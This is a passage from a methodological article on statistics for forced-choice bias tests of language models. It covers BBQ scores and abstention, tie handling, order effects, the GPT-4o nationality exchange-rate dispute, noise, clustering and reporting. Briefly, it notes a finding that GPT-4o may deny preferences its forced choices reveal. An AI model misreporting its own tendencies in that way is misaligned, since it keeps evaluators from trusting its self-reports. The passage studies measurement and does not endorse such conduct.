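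BBQ also includes the reverse question, "Who was not forgetful?" An answer counts as stereotyped if it names the older person as forgetful or the younger one as not forgetful.

*PakBBQ*, which adapts the benchmark to Pakistan, gives the score for ambiguous questions in its usual form. In words, *PakBBQ* (2025) defines it as

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown" − 1)

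Accuracy here is the share of "unknown" answers, so the formula simplifies to

bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) ÷ all answers

Suppose a model gives six stereotyped answers, four anti-stereotyped answers and 90 answers of "unknown", which are treated as ties. The score is 2%, the stereotyped share minus the anti-stereotyped share. This difference is the same whether the tester counts ties as non-picks (6% minus 4%) or splits them evenly between the two sides (51% minus 49%). Dropping the ties would give 20% (60% minus 40%).

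The score therefore shrinks as a model abstains more. Very different models can have the same score:

| Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unknown | BBQ bias score | Gap among the picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 0 | 2% | 2 points |
| 6 | 4 | 90 | 2% | 20 points |
| 2 | 0 | 98 | 2% | 100 points |

Shrinking the score is reasonable for estimating how often users will see stereotyped answers, minus how often they will see answers that go against the stereotype. But it is misleading for judging whether a model's remaining answers follow a stereotype. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 99.5% of the time in the comparative test, so a BBQ score computed from its answers could not exceed about 0.5%, even though Marcuzzi and colleagues' method gives 8.2 points and the gap on prompts where the model made a pick was far larger.

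Papers that use the score sometimes overlook the difference between neutral answers and balanced errors. *MASCRDM* (2026), a study of compliance risks in model training, interprets a value near zero as balanced behaviour. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) treats answering "unknown" every time as equivalent to choosing stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers equally often. Both behaviours produce the same score, but a model that names a forgetful person without any evidence is wrong every time, even if it picks old and young people equally often. Accuracy reveals the difference, so the two figures should be reported together.

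The version for questions with a known answer leaves out the first factor, so a model that always abstains gets a misleading score. *MASCRDM* avoids division by zero by replacing a count of zero picks with one. A model that answers "unknown" to everything then has a stereotyped share of 0 ÷ 1 and a score of 100 × (2 × 0 − 1), or −100, which is also the score for the strongest possible anti-stereotypical bias.

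### Rankings based on the remaining picks

Dropping neutral answers can make a ranking clearer or leave too little data to produce one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues found both effects in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which ranked values such as truthfulness and privacy instead of demographic groups. They asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more in general and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas.

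When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. After the researchers dropped those answers, the rank correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's general preferences and its forced choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. The model had presumably given neutral answers where its preference was weak, so the remaining answers predicted its choices better.

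When the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. So few picks remained that the rankings became unstable. The same models could appear consistent or inconsistent depending on where the tester allowed them to decline. Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers from their own analysis because many ties would have prevented a full ranking, but they recommend modelling such answers explicitly in future work.

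### GPT-4o and the value of human lives

The treatment of ties is central to a dispute about whether GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times. They presented every comparison in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome an average utility and a spread.

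To compare lives in different countries, they varied the number of people and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a similar test of religions, the rate was about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The researchers described such results as "deeply ingrained biases".

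A model can have an exchange rate of ten to one while choosing the Japanese person only 69% of the time. Thurstone's model predicts that percentage if the utility of one Japanese life exceeds that of one American life by 0.69 and each has a spread of 1. The exchange rate also depends on a, which measures how strongly utility responds to the number of lives. If a is 1 for both countries, the rate is e^0.69, or about 2. If a is 0.3, the rate is e^(0.69 ÷ 0.3), or about 10. Exchange rates therefore combine a preference between countries with insensitivity to the number of lives.

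#### Order effects as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models, which had no neutral option, expressed indifference by giving the same letter whichever option came first. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. The order effect appeared only when the two options were about equally attractive. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

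If a model's pick reverses when the two options are swapped, combining the two orders gives a 50–50 result, the same as splitting a tie. The researchers found that combining the orders made their utility models considerably better at predicting held-out choices, and they took this as strong evidence that the order effect represents indifference.

The example with the car is persuasive, but the improvement in prediction could have another explanation. A model might tend to answer "A" unless it has a strong preference. Combining the orders would cancel that tendency too, and improve the predictions just as much. Some comparisons recorded as 50–50 would then involve a slight preference. Either way, order effects alone cannot explain the differences between countries, because a model that always picked the same letter would value every country equally.

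#### The test with a neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about all pairs of the same 11 countries, in both directions, and averaged three trials. One version used a four-point scale that required the model to favour one country, and the other added a middle option, "No preference".

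On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose the neutral midpoint in 100% of comparisons, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask the question, and that a forced choice alone is poor evidence of a built-in bias.

Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves, so the test cannot show whether the ten-to-one rate is accurate. The uniform scores follow from the neutral answers, because a midpoint rating gives each country half a point, as splitting a tie does. If Khan and colleagues had dropped the neutral answers instead, they would have had no data left.

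The two findings are compatible. GPT-4o declines to rank nationalities when it can, but leans systematically when it has to choose. If it were indifferent, its forced answers should have been random or determined by position, and the countries' scores close to equal. Its neutral answers show that the lean is too weak to stop it from declining, but they don't show that the lean is absent. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated something similar, noting that GPT-4o may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

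The forced-choice result is more relevant to a system that must rank people and cannot abstain, while the result with a neutral option is a better guide to how the model would answer a user who asked whether some lives are worth more. Neither result justifies describing a single exchange rate as the model's settled valuation of human life.

#### Changing the task

A later study gives another reason to be cautious about exact exchange rates. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility method with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not GPT-4o. They presented the same choices on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least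 two contexts.

For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate differently, as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities measured from "no change". This ratio becomes unstable when one utility is close to zero, which may account for some of the much larger shifts they found for other pairs. A 2.47-fold shift would not erase a ten-to-one preference, but it is large enough that a rate from one bare prompt should not be taken to represent a model's behavior in every task.

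In one analysis of which countries the models preferred, Trhlik and colleagues also treated ties differently from Mazeika and colleagues, whose study they set out to test. They kept only choices that agreed in both orders, about 80% of the total, and dropped the reversed picks, which Mazeika and colleagues had split. If the remaining 80% favoured one country by 60 to 40, splitting the other 20% evenly would reduce its share only from 60% to 58%. At the 90% tie rate in the opening example, its share would fall to 51%.

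## Averaging and sampling error

Most published bias figures are averages over both orders of the options, many questions, and often several groups. An average can understate a real preference or cancel out two opposite ones, and an average of absolute values can show a bias where there is none. These figures also vary by chance, usually by more than a simple formula suggests.

### Averaging over option order

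Presenting each comparison in both orders stops an order effect from favouring one group, but the effect can still hide how strong the model's preference is.

Bhetwal and colleagues measured both effects in their test of first names. For each model, they fitted a regression that uses order and differences in gender, age, popularity and race to predict the log odds of choosing the name listed second. All five models favoured the name listed first, with odds between 2.49 and 22.08 to one. Order had a larger effect than gender in every model.

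Suppose a model's log odds of picking the first name are 3.09, as for Phi-3.5-mini, and it also has a preference for one group worth 0.4. The preferred name then gets these results:

- **Listed first:** 3.09 + 0.4 = 3.49, or 97.0%
- **Listed second:** −3.09 + 0.4 = −2.69, or 6.4%
- **Average of the two percentages:** 51.7%

With no order effect, the same preference would give 59.9%. The order decides nearly every answer, so the preference can change only a few.

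Averaging the two log odds instead of the percentages gives (3.49 − 2.69) ÷ 2 = 0.4, which is the original preference. A regression that includes order does the same for all comparisons at once. The table applies the calculation to each model's gender effect, leaving out the regression's other terms:

| Model | Order effect (log odds) | Preference for women's names (log odds) | Women's share, averaged over orders | Women's share with no order effect |
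|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.09 | 0.44 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.36 | 0.49 | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 1.56 | 0.58 | 58.4% | 64.1% |
| Mistral | 1.21 | 0.79 | 63.9% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 55.0% | 56.1% |

Llama has the weakest gender preference of the five, but its averaged share is further from 50% than Phi's or Qwen's. Ranking by selection frequency would therefore put some models in the wrong order. The paper's tables list conflicting versions of the Llama and Gemma models it tested, though all five models are small and open.

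The regression can't recover the information lost to the order effect. Detecting a preference of 0.4 takes about six times as many comparisons with an order effect of 3.09 as with none.

### Order effects that change direction

A regression with a single order term assumes that the order effect is the same in every comparison, but Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that it can reverse. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between résumés and between paint colours for a child's room, with the options sorted into four levels of quality. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor.

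If half of a test's comparisons have an order effect of +3.09 and the other half −3.09, the model picks the first option half the time overall. A regression with one order term therefore estimates the order effect as zero, and it estimates the group preference as 0.07 instead of 0.4. Giving each level of quality its own order term solves the problem, provided the tester knows which candidates the model rates as good.

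Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also affects the averaged result. At temperature zero, a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In the colour test, all three models at this setting picked the same position at least 98% of the time within each quality level, so averaging over the two orders gave each colour a selection frequency of almost exactly 50%. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour.

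Yin and colleagues use an invented example to show how randomness changes the effect of order. One option is worth 5 to the model, the other is worth 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever option comes first wins. With some random variation in the first option's value, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it is first and 37.5% when it is second, which averages to 62.5%.

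Counting a reversed pick as a tie may hide a weak preference, and a bias test run only at temperature zero could miss it.

Reversing a list of three options leaves the middle one in the middle, so it cannot cancel a preference for that position. GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour in one quality level at temperature zero. Using all six orders, or three that put each option in each position once, prevents such a preference from favouring one group.

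In the résumé test, GPT-4o-mini picked women in 55.7% of mixed pairs at temperature 1. In a separate analysis at temperature zero, it picked the candidate in the favoured position in 92.8% of mixed pairs and 93.6% of same-gender pairs. The order effect was larger than the gender effect in all three models. These models are old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer ones, but a tester can easily check whether the order effect changes with quality.

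### Opposite biases that cancel

Averaging over questions can hide a bias even if order has no effect. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested reward models on StereoSet's pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. One model, Skywork-8B, had log odds of −0.037 for the anti-stereotypical sentence, which looks almost neutral. The results by type of stereotype are very different:

| Stereotype about | Log odds | Anti-stereotypical picks | Share |
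|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.560 | 88 of 242 | 36.4% |
| Profession | −0.315 | 349 of 827 | 42.2% |
| Race | +0.289 | 558 of 976 | 57.2% |
| Religion | +0.416 | 47 of 78 | 60.3% |
| All | −0.037 | 1,042 of 2,123 | 49.1% |

The paper reports the log odds, and the counts can be calculated from them. Weighting the four types equally doesn't help, because their average share is 49.0%.

The same pattern appears in the study's 16 dedicated reward models. Twelve significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the reverse of either. On race, seven leaned each way. An overall score would hide the direction most of these models share on gender and occupation.

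An absolute average avoids cancellation by ignoring the sign of each departure. Skywork-8B's four shares differ from 50% by −13.6, −7.8, +7.2 and +10.3 points, so the signed average is −1.0 points and the absolute average is 9.7 points.

In the running example, A's signed average over the four questions is 0 for both Model 2 and Model 3. The absolute average is 30 for Model 2 but still 0 for Model 3, because Model 3's leans cancel within each question. An absolute average only reveals biases that are visible in the individual scores being averaged.

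Together, the signed and absolute averages show how consistently a model's preferences lean in one direction. In a test of pronouns, Ghazaryan and Dönmez subtracted the male version's score from the female version's for each of 60 occupations. For Skywork-8B, the signed average was −0.873 and the absolute average was 1.253, a ratio of 0.70 ignoring sign, so most of the model's preferences favoured the male version. For InternLM2-7B, the averages were 0.005 and 0.072, a ratio of 0.07, so its preferences for male and female versions nearly balanced.

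Unlike the absolute averages, the ratio does not depend on a reward model's scoring scale. Even so, Ghazaryan and Dönmez cite the very low absolute average of a third model, ArmoRM-8B, as one sign that the model is almost unbiased.

### How noise inflates absolute averages

Random errors tend to cancel in a signed average but add up in an absolute average. Even if a group's true departure from 50% is zero, its observed departure will be a little above or below zero, and taking the absolute value makes both count as bias. If the errors are normally distributed, such a group's absolute departure averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors.

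A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a selection rate p from n independent exposures, it is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The table shows what an unbiased model would produce in a test with a chance rate of 50%:

| Exposures per group | Standard error (points) | Expected absolute average (points) | Expected gap between the highest and lowest of 12 groups (points) |
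|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 35 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 4 |

The last column is for groups tested separately, and the gap would be slightly larger if the 12 groups competed with each other.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that noise inflates several common summaries of differences between groups, including the average absolute deviation and the variance. The inflation is largest when some groups are small. A benchmark with few pictures of disabled people and many of men and women could therefore make a model look more biased about disability than about gender, even if it treated everyone alike. Lum and colleagues warn that such errors can lead developers to retrain a model unnecessarily and make it worse for everyone.

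The expected variance between the observed rates equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so subtracting that average removes the bias from sampling error. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces this correction to William Cochran's work in 1954 and notes that researchers usually replace a negative result with zero.

For Skywork-8B's four types of stereotype, correcting for sampling noise lowers the standard deviation only from 11.5 to 11.0 points, so noise explains little of the spread. If the model were unbiased and each group had 22 exposures, the same correction would remove nearly all of the spread.

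A confidence interval around an absolute average can also be misleading. Because the average is never negative, the interval will almost always exclude zero, even when there is no bias. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data, inflates the average further because each new sample adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues correct for both sources of noise. On a real dataset about income, the uncorrected summaries showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected ones did not.

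*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why a tester might still want an absolute average. The study gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls and asked them for a priority from 1 to 5. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described a suspect as a Black man. Such details raised the priority in some scenarios and lowered it in others, so a signed average would have hidden some of their effect. Guey and colleagues compared the absolute averages for religious appearance, gender and race, and found the largest effects for religious appearance.

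They also found that bias mostly disappeared when the call made the right priority obvious. This is plausible, but noise could account for part of the difference. If a model gives an obvious emergency the same priority every time, both versions of the call get the same score and the absolute difference is zero. An ambiguous call may get scores that vary between runs, which raises the absolute difference even if the suspect's description has no effect.

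### Answers that are not independent

The standard error formula assumes that the answers are independent. In bias tests, many answers share a name, template or picture, and anything unusual about it affects them all. Statisticians call such a set of answers a cluster.

If every cluster contains m answers and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

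1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose a tester collects 4,000 answers about 20 names, 200 for each, and the correlation between answers about the same name is only 0.02. The design effect is 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.98, so the 4,000 answers give about as much precision as 800 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

#### Names and templates

As in the physician-choice audit, models can respond to individual names and not just to the groups those names signal. In Yin and colleagues' test, all the names were common among white Americans, but Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. If the two names had represented different ethnic groups, the result would have looked like ethnic bias. Testing more names would have helped prevent this error, but collecting more answers about the same two would not.

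Templates can be an even larger source of error. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, gave eight models 200 statements about stereotypes in 401 templates, which varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective, the sentiment and the wording. They then drew 10,000 simulated tests from the answers, each with 200 answers per model, and compared the scores with the average over 360 of the templates:

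| Source of the 200 answers | Average error (points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random selection across all templates | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Balanced selection across 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Taking 200 answers from one template gives an error 5.7 times as large as selecting 200 answers at random. Because error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the 200 answers from one template give an estimate about as precise as six randomly selected answers would. Once the answers are spread widely, balancing the conditions as well adds little benefit.

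Most of this error probably comes from changes in the task and setting rather than small differences in wording. In a separate test, Gan and colleagues asked the same yes-or-no question in five equivalent ways, and 17.1% of model-statement pairs got different answers. Some of those answers would have changed even without rewording, since three identical prompts gave inconsistent answers for 6.3% of statements, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings.

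#### Repeated prompts

Repeating a prompt measures how much a model's answers vary, but adds little information about other prompts. Guey and colleagues ran each version of a call 30 times at temperature zero, using ten different opening and closing phrases three times each. If the model answers identical prompts identically, there are only ten distinct results. The researchers treated all 30 as independent in their t-tests, which could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7.

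Their tests also ignored that both versions of a call used the same phrases, which tends to make the standard error too large. The published statistics do not show which error is greater. Averaging the repeats and then comparing the two versions phrase by phrase would avoid both.

#### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap keeps related answers together. For a test in which each answer belongs to one template, it works like this:

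1. Draw templates at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Include every answer to each drawn template, twice if the template was drawn twice.
3. Recalculate the bias statistic.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez use this approach for their occupation statistics, drawing whole occupations 10,000 times. For the overall preference between male and female pronouns, however, they draw single pairs of sentences. Skywork-8B's log odds of −1.012 have an interval from −1.31 to −0.73, almost exactly what a formula that assumes independent answers gives. But each occupation supplies four of the 240 pairs. If answers about the same occupation had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would run from about −1.41 to −0.62, which still excludes zero.

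The bootstrap interval leaves out a larger source of uncertainty, the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence, Skywork-8B's log odds changed from −1.012 to −0.440. The interval does not include the second value because a bootstrap only captures variation in the data, and every resampled pair came from the first version of the prompt.

Estimating sampling error takes more care for forced choices between named people, because each comparison involves two names. A tester can resample names instead of comparisons, or fit a regression with a separate random effect for each name. Neither method works well with only three or four names per group.

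### Fisher's exact test and many comparisons

Fisher's exact test, which Raj and colleagues use for VIGNETTE's results, works with small samples, but it still assumes independent answers.

VIGNETTE's design makes this doubtful, because the 22 exposures of a religious label in one activity use only two pictures. For Buddhists and cooking, for example, one picture of a man appears in 11 pairs and one picture of a woman in the other 11.

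Suppose the model picks Buddhists half the time in every other activity. The picture of the Buddhist man cooking shows an especially professional kitchen, and the model picks him in all 11 pairs. It picks the Buddhist woman in 6 of 11. Fisher's test compares 17 out of 22 with 50% elsewhere and gives a p-value of about 0.02, so one unusual picture has produced a significant result about Buddhists and cooking. With ten pictures of each identity in each activity, one unusual picture would affect the result much less.

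Running many tests also increases the number of false positives. With 167 identities and 75 activities, VIGNETTE can produce 12,525 log-odds ratios for each question and model. At the usual 5% threshold, up to 626 could be significant by chance. The actual number would be lower because Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, but Raj and colleagues do not mention any correction for multiple testing.

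The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000004 here. That is a sensible standard for a claim that a model is biased about one particular identity and activity, but it would miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, which suits a search for patterns worth testing again.

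### Testing for parity

A non-significant result does not show that a model is unbiased. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that ArmoRM-8B preferred the female pronoun in about 122 of 240 pairs, with log odds of 0.033 and an interval from −0.22 to 0.29. They describe the model as essentially unbiased on this test. But the interval corresponds to preferring the female version in 44.5% to 57.2% of pairs, so the data are also compatible with a rate about seven points above 50%.

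ArmoRM-8B would fail an equivalence test with bounds of 45% and 55%, like the one in the physician-choice audit, because 240 pairs are too few to establish parity. Failing the test would not show that the model is biased.

The standard version of the test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval. If the true rate is exactly 50% and the answers are independent, an 80% chance of passing requires about 860 comparisons for bounds of ±5 points and about 9,500 for ±1.5 points. Clustered answers require more comparisons in both cases.

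### How precise VIGNETTE's scores are

VIGNETTE contains more than 30 million images, but many of its scores for single identities seem to be based on very few answers. The exposure counts below are inferences from the paper's design and tables, and readers can check them against the data that Raj and colleagues have released.

#### The scores for Christians

All ten published polarity scores for Christians are multiples of 1/22, allowing for rounding. For example, −50.00 is −11/22, −31.82 is −7/22 and −13.64 is −3/22. This matches the design's 22 comparisons per word.

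The fractions also suggest that the table covers a single model. If the scores were averages over three models, they would usually be multiples of 1/66, and the chance that all ten would also be multiples of 1/22 would be about one in 59,000.

If both of the selection frequencies behind a polarity score are near 50%, and each comes from 22 independent comparisons, the score's standard error is

100 × √(0.25 ÷ 22 + 0.25 ÷ 22) = 15.1 points

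The 95% margin is therefore about ±30 points. Only three of the ten scores are further from zero than that: −50.0 for "creative" and −31.8 for both "logical" and "moral". Fisher's test is stricter, giving a score of −31.8 a p-value of about 0.07 when frequencies are near 50%.

Even the score for "creative" is less surprising given that each model has 360 polarity scores, from 12 religions and 30 word pairs. If a model picked at random, about one in three such sets of 360 would contain a score at least 50 points from zero.

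The ten scores are more convincing as a group. Nine are negative, and their average is −23.2. If they were independent, the average would have a margin of error of about ±9 points, but all ten depend on the same two portraits, one of a Christian man and one of a Christian woman. The results are reasonable evidence that the model judged these two pictures and their labels unfavourably. Other portraits of Christians could produce a different average.

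The Mafia's scores are harder to interpret because the sample size is unclear. All eleven are multiples of 1/528, which could come from 528 comparisons per word or from a combination of smaller samples, such as 44 and 48. The margin of error would be about ±6 points with 528 comparisons and ±20 with the smaller samples.

#### The check on newer models

In their small test of newer models, Raj and colleagues balanced the 100 cooking pairs across the eight dimensions. If that means 12 or 13 pairs per dimension, the nationality pairs contain about 25 people, roughly one for each of the 26 nationalities. "Man" and "woman" would appear about 12 times each, while more than half of the 54 socioeconomic labels would not appear.

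An identity with one exposure can only have a selection frequency of 0% or 100%. Raj and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash disagree on identities such as "Argentinian" and "professor". Two models that chose by coin toss would disagree on roughly half of all identities with one exposure, so these differences are weak evidence about either model.

The researchers repeated the test with the same identities but used pictures from a different image generator, and models again seldom picked Chinese and Russian people. Two sets of pictures are better evidence than one, but they may still provide only two comparisons per nationality for each model.

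#### Real photographs and synthetic images

VIGNETTE's test of ten racial and gender groups is larger. For most of the models, the percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests that each group appeared 48 times. Llama 3.2 picked Black women as programmers in about two of those 48 appearances, with an exact 95% interval from 0.5% to 14%. Chance variation in the answers cannot explain a result so far below 50%, but the particular photographs could if the test used only a few.

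The results for real and synthetic images agree too closely. For Llama 3.2, the frequencies for all ten groups match to within 0.01 points in both cooking and programming. For GPT-5.2, 19 of the 20 frequencies match. The exception is East Asian men as programmers, at 3.75% with real photographs and 43.75% with synthetic images. But 3.75% is not a multiple of 1/48, so it is probably a misprint for 43.75%.

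Two independent samples of 48 answers should differ by about seven points on average when the true rate is 30%. Raj and colleagues present the agreement between results from synthetic images and photographs as evidence that synthetic images give realistic results. But the models may have responded only to the labels in the answer options, with almost no randomness, or some of the same responses may appear in both sets of results. Either way, the match would not show that synthetic images are a good substitute for photographs.

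## Choosing a statistic and reporting it

A precise interval is little use around a statistic that answers the wrong question. This is an easy mistake to make, because each of the three invented models looks unbiased on at least two of the four statistics. The table gives A's results, with a model that tosses a coin for comparison:

| | Selection frequency, all questions | Log-odds ratio, chef against programmer | PairComp with B | Polarity, friendly – unfriendly |
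|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 2.74 | 0 | +60 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 0 | +60 | 0 |

Only selection frequency distinguishes Model 1 from the coin toss, and only PairComp distinguishes Model 3 from it. Model 2 differs from the coin toss on two statistics because it reverses its preference for both roles and traits. If Model 2 picked A 80% of the time for both trait words, its polarity score would be zero, but its log-odds ratio would still be 2.74.

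All four statistics together can still miss a strong bias. Suppose another model picks A in 80% of comparisons for both jobs, but in only 20% for both "friendly" and "unfriendly". A's overall selection frequency is 50% and the other three statistics are zero, the same as for the coin toss. VIGNETTE's results suggest that this could happen in practice, because the models tested often picked Black, Moroccan and Nepali people for roles but rated them poorly on traits. Reporting selection frequency separately for decisions and traits would reveal the pattern.

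### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Statistic | Companion figure | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the model pick least overall? | Selection frequency | Chance rate and tie rate | Opposite leans cancel, or groups face different opponents |
| Whom does it steer towards certain roles? | Log-odds ratio, one role against the others | Selection frequency in each role | Exposures are few and rates are near 0% or 100% |
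| Whose chances depend on the rival? | PairComp | Win-rate matrix and Bradley–Terry residuals | One opponent is strong or weak against everyone |
| Whom does it link to bad traits? | Polarity score | Mean of the two selection frequencies | The model declines more often for unfavourable words |

Similar-sounding questions can need different statistics. If a model picks women in 30% of comparisons for every role, it disfavours them as programmers, but it does not steer them away from programming in particular. An employer with one programming vacancy needs the selection frequency for that role. A recruitment agency that matches applicants to many kinds of job also needs the log-odds ratio, because a model could place men and women equally often while sending women to the worse-paid jobs.

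PairComp is the least suitable of the four to report alone, because it can't distinguish a rival that beats every other group from one with a special advantage over a single group. With only two groups, the tester should report the plain win rate instead.

For traits, the two selection frequencies are often clearer than the polarity score itself, and they take hardly more space.

### What to publish

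A reader needs the following to check a forced-choice result:

- the counts for every pair and question, with a separate column for ties
- the same counts for each option order and each template or name
- the chance rate
- the main gap in percentage points, with an odds ratio
- intervals that allow for clustered answers
- the main statistic and the rule for ties, both fixed before anyone sees the data

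The count table matters most, because readers can calculate any of the four statistics from it but can't recover the counts from the statistics. It doesn't have to be long. Model 2, with three pairs, four questions and two orders, needs 24 rows. VIGNETTE's 26 nationalities would need 650 rows per question, which is still a small spreadsheet.

The table needs a column for ties even if the prompt offers no neutral option. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) gave Li and colleagues' two-option questions to a range of language models, and some heavily safety-trained models responded that the question could not be answered.

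Reporting the counts by template lets readers calculate a clustered interval. Suppose a model picks A in 160 of 200 comparisons, drawn from 25 templates with eight comparisons each. That total could mean that it picks A about 80% of the time in each template, or always in 20 templates and never in the other five. The simple formula gives a margin of ±5.5 points in both cases, but in the second the margin should be about ±16, because all eight comparisons in a template give the same result.

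Fixing the statistic in advance stops a tester from choosing whichever one gives the most striking result. Four statistics and three ways of treating ties make 12 possible analyses. If these were independent, an unbiased model would have a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The actual chance is lower because the analyses overlap, but it rises if the tester also chooses among groups or questions. Unplanned analyses are worth publishing if the tester labels them as exploratory.

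### An example for Model 2

Suppose the tester chose the difference between chef and programmer as the main result. Each question used 25 templates of its own, and each template supplied four comparisons per pair, two in each order. If answers about A from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the results paragraph could read:

> Model 2 picked A as the chef in 160 of 200 comparisons (80%, 95% interval 73% to 87%) and as the programmer in 40 of 200 (20%, 13% to 27%). Random picking would give 50% for each role. The difference of 60 percentage points (50 to 70) was our planned main result and corresponds to an odds ratio of 16 (8 to 30). B and C each had a selection frequency of 35% as chef and 65% as programmer. In each role, the model picked A equally often against B and C, so we found no sign that the opponent mattered. In a secondary test, the model picked A as the friendly one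 in 80% of comparisons and as the unfriendly one in 20%, a polarity score of +60. Both option orders gave the same rates, and there were no ties. The intervals allow for answers that share a template. These results describe choices between two people, not ratings of one person. The full counts are in the attached file.

The odds ratio of 16 comes from the original counts, so its logarithm is 2.77, not the smoothed 2.74.

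A tester who follows the same checklist could still reach the wrong conclusion by planning to use the wrong statistic. A's selection frequency over all 800 exposures is 50%, with a 90% interval from 47% to 53%. This would pass an equivalence test with bounds of 45% and 55%, so the tester could report parity even though the model picks A four times as often for one job as for the other.

### One headline number or several

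A single headline number is easy to compare between models and between versions of the same model. It also leaves a developer less room to advertise whichever of several figures looks best. Both advantages matter to buyers choosing among a dozen models, because most buyers will not read a matrix of win rates.

Jeong and colleagues argue against relying on one score. They compared 30 models on more than a million prompts, using six measures, including accuracy, bias scores, the distribution of answers and the rate of "unknown" answers. Accuracy on BBQ questions with a known answer varied substantially between dimensions such as age, religion and disability, so a model's average was a poor guide to how it treated any particular group.

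One of Jeong and colleagues' measures is the unknown-flip rate, the share of a base model's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers that become "unknown" after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. These flips can improve a headline score without changing whom the model favours. At a flip rate of 90%, the BBQ bias score can fall by nine-tenths while the remaining answers split as before. Jeong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning works mainly through abstention in the models they studied.

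Their framework is also limited, because it mostly measures how similar models are to each other, and two nearly identical models can be equally biased. Measuring similarity helps check whether a new release behaves like the old one, but a buyer still needs to know whether the old one was acceptable.

The best compromise is to report one main statistic, chosen for the intended use, alongside its companion figure and the count table. Averaging the four statistics into a composite would be worse than reporting any one of them, because they have different units and readers could not tell from the composite whether to look for a favoured group, a skewed role or a cycle.

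### Thresholds for concern

A fixed threshold prevents a tester from deciding what counts as a serious bias after seeing the results. It also gives a developer a definite target, as the four-fifths rule does for employers.

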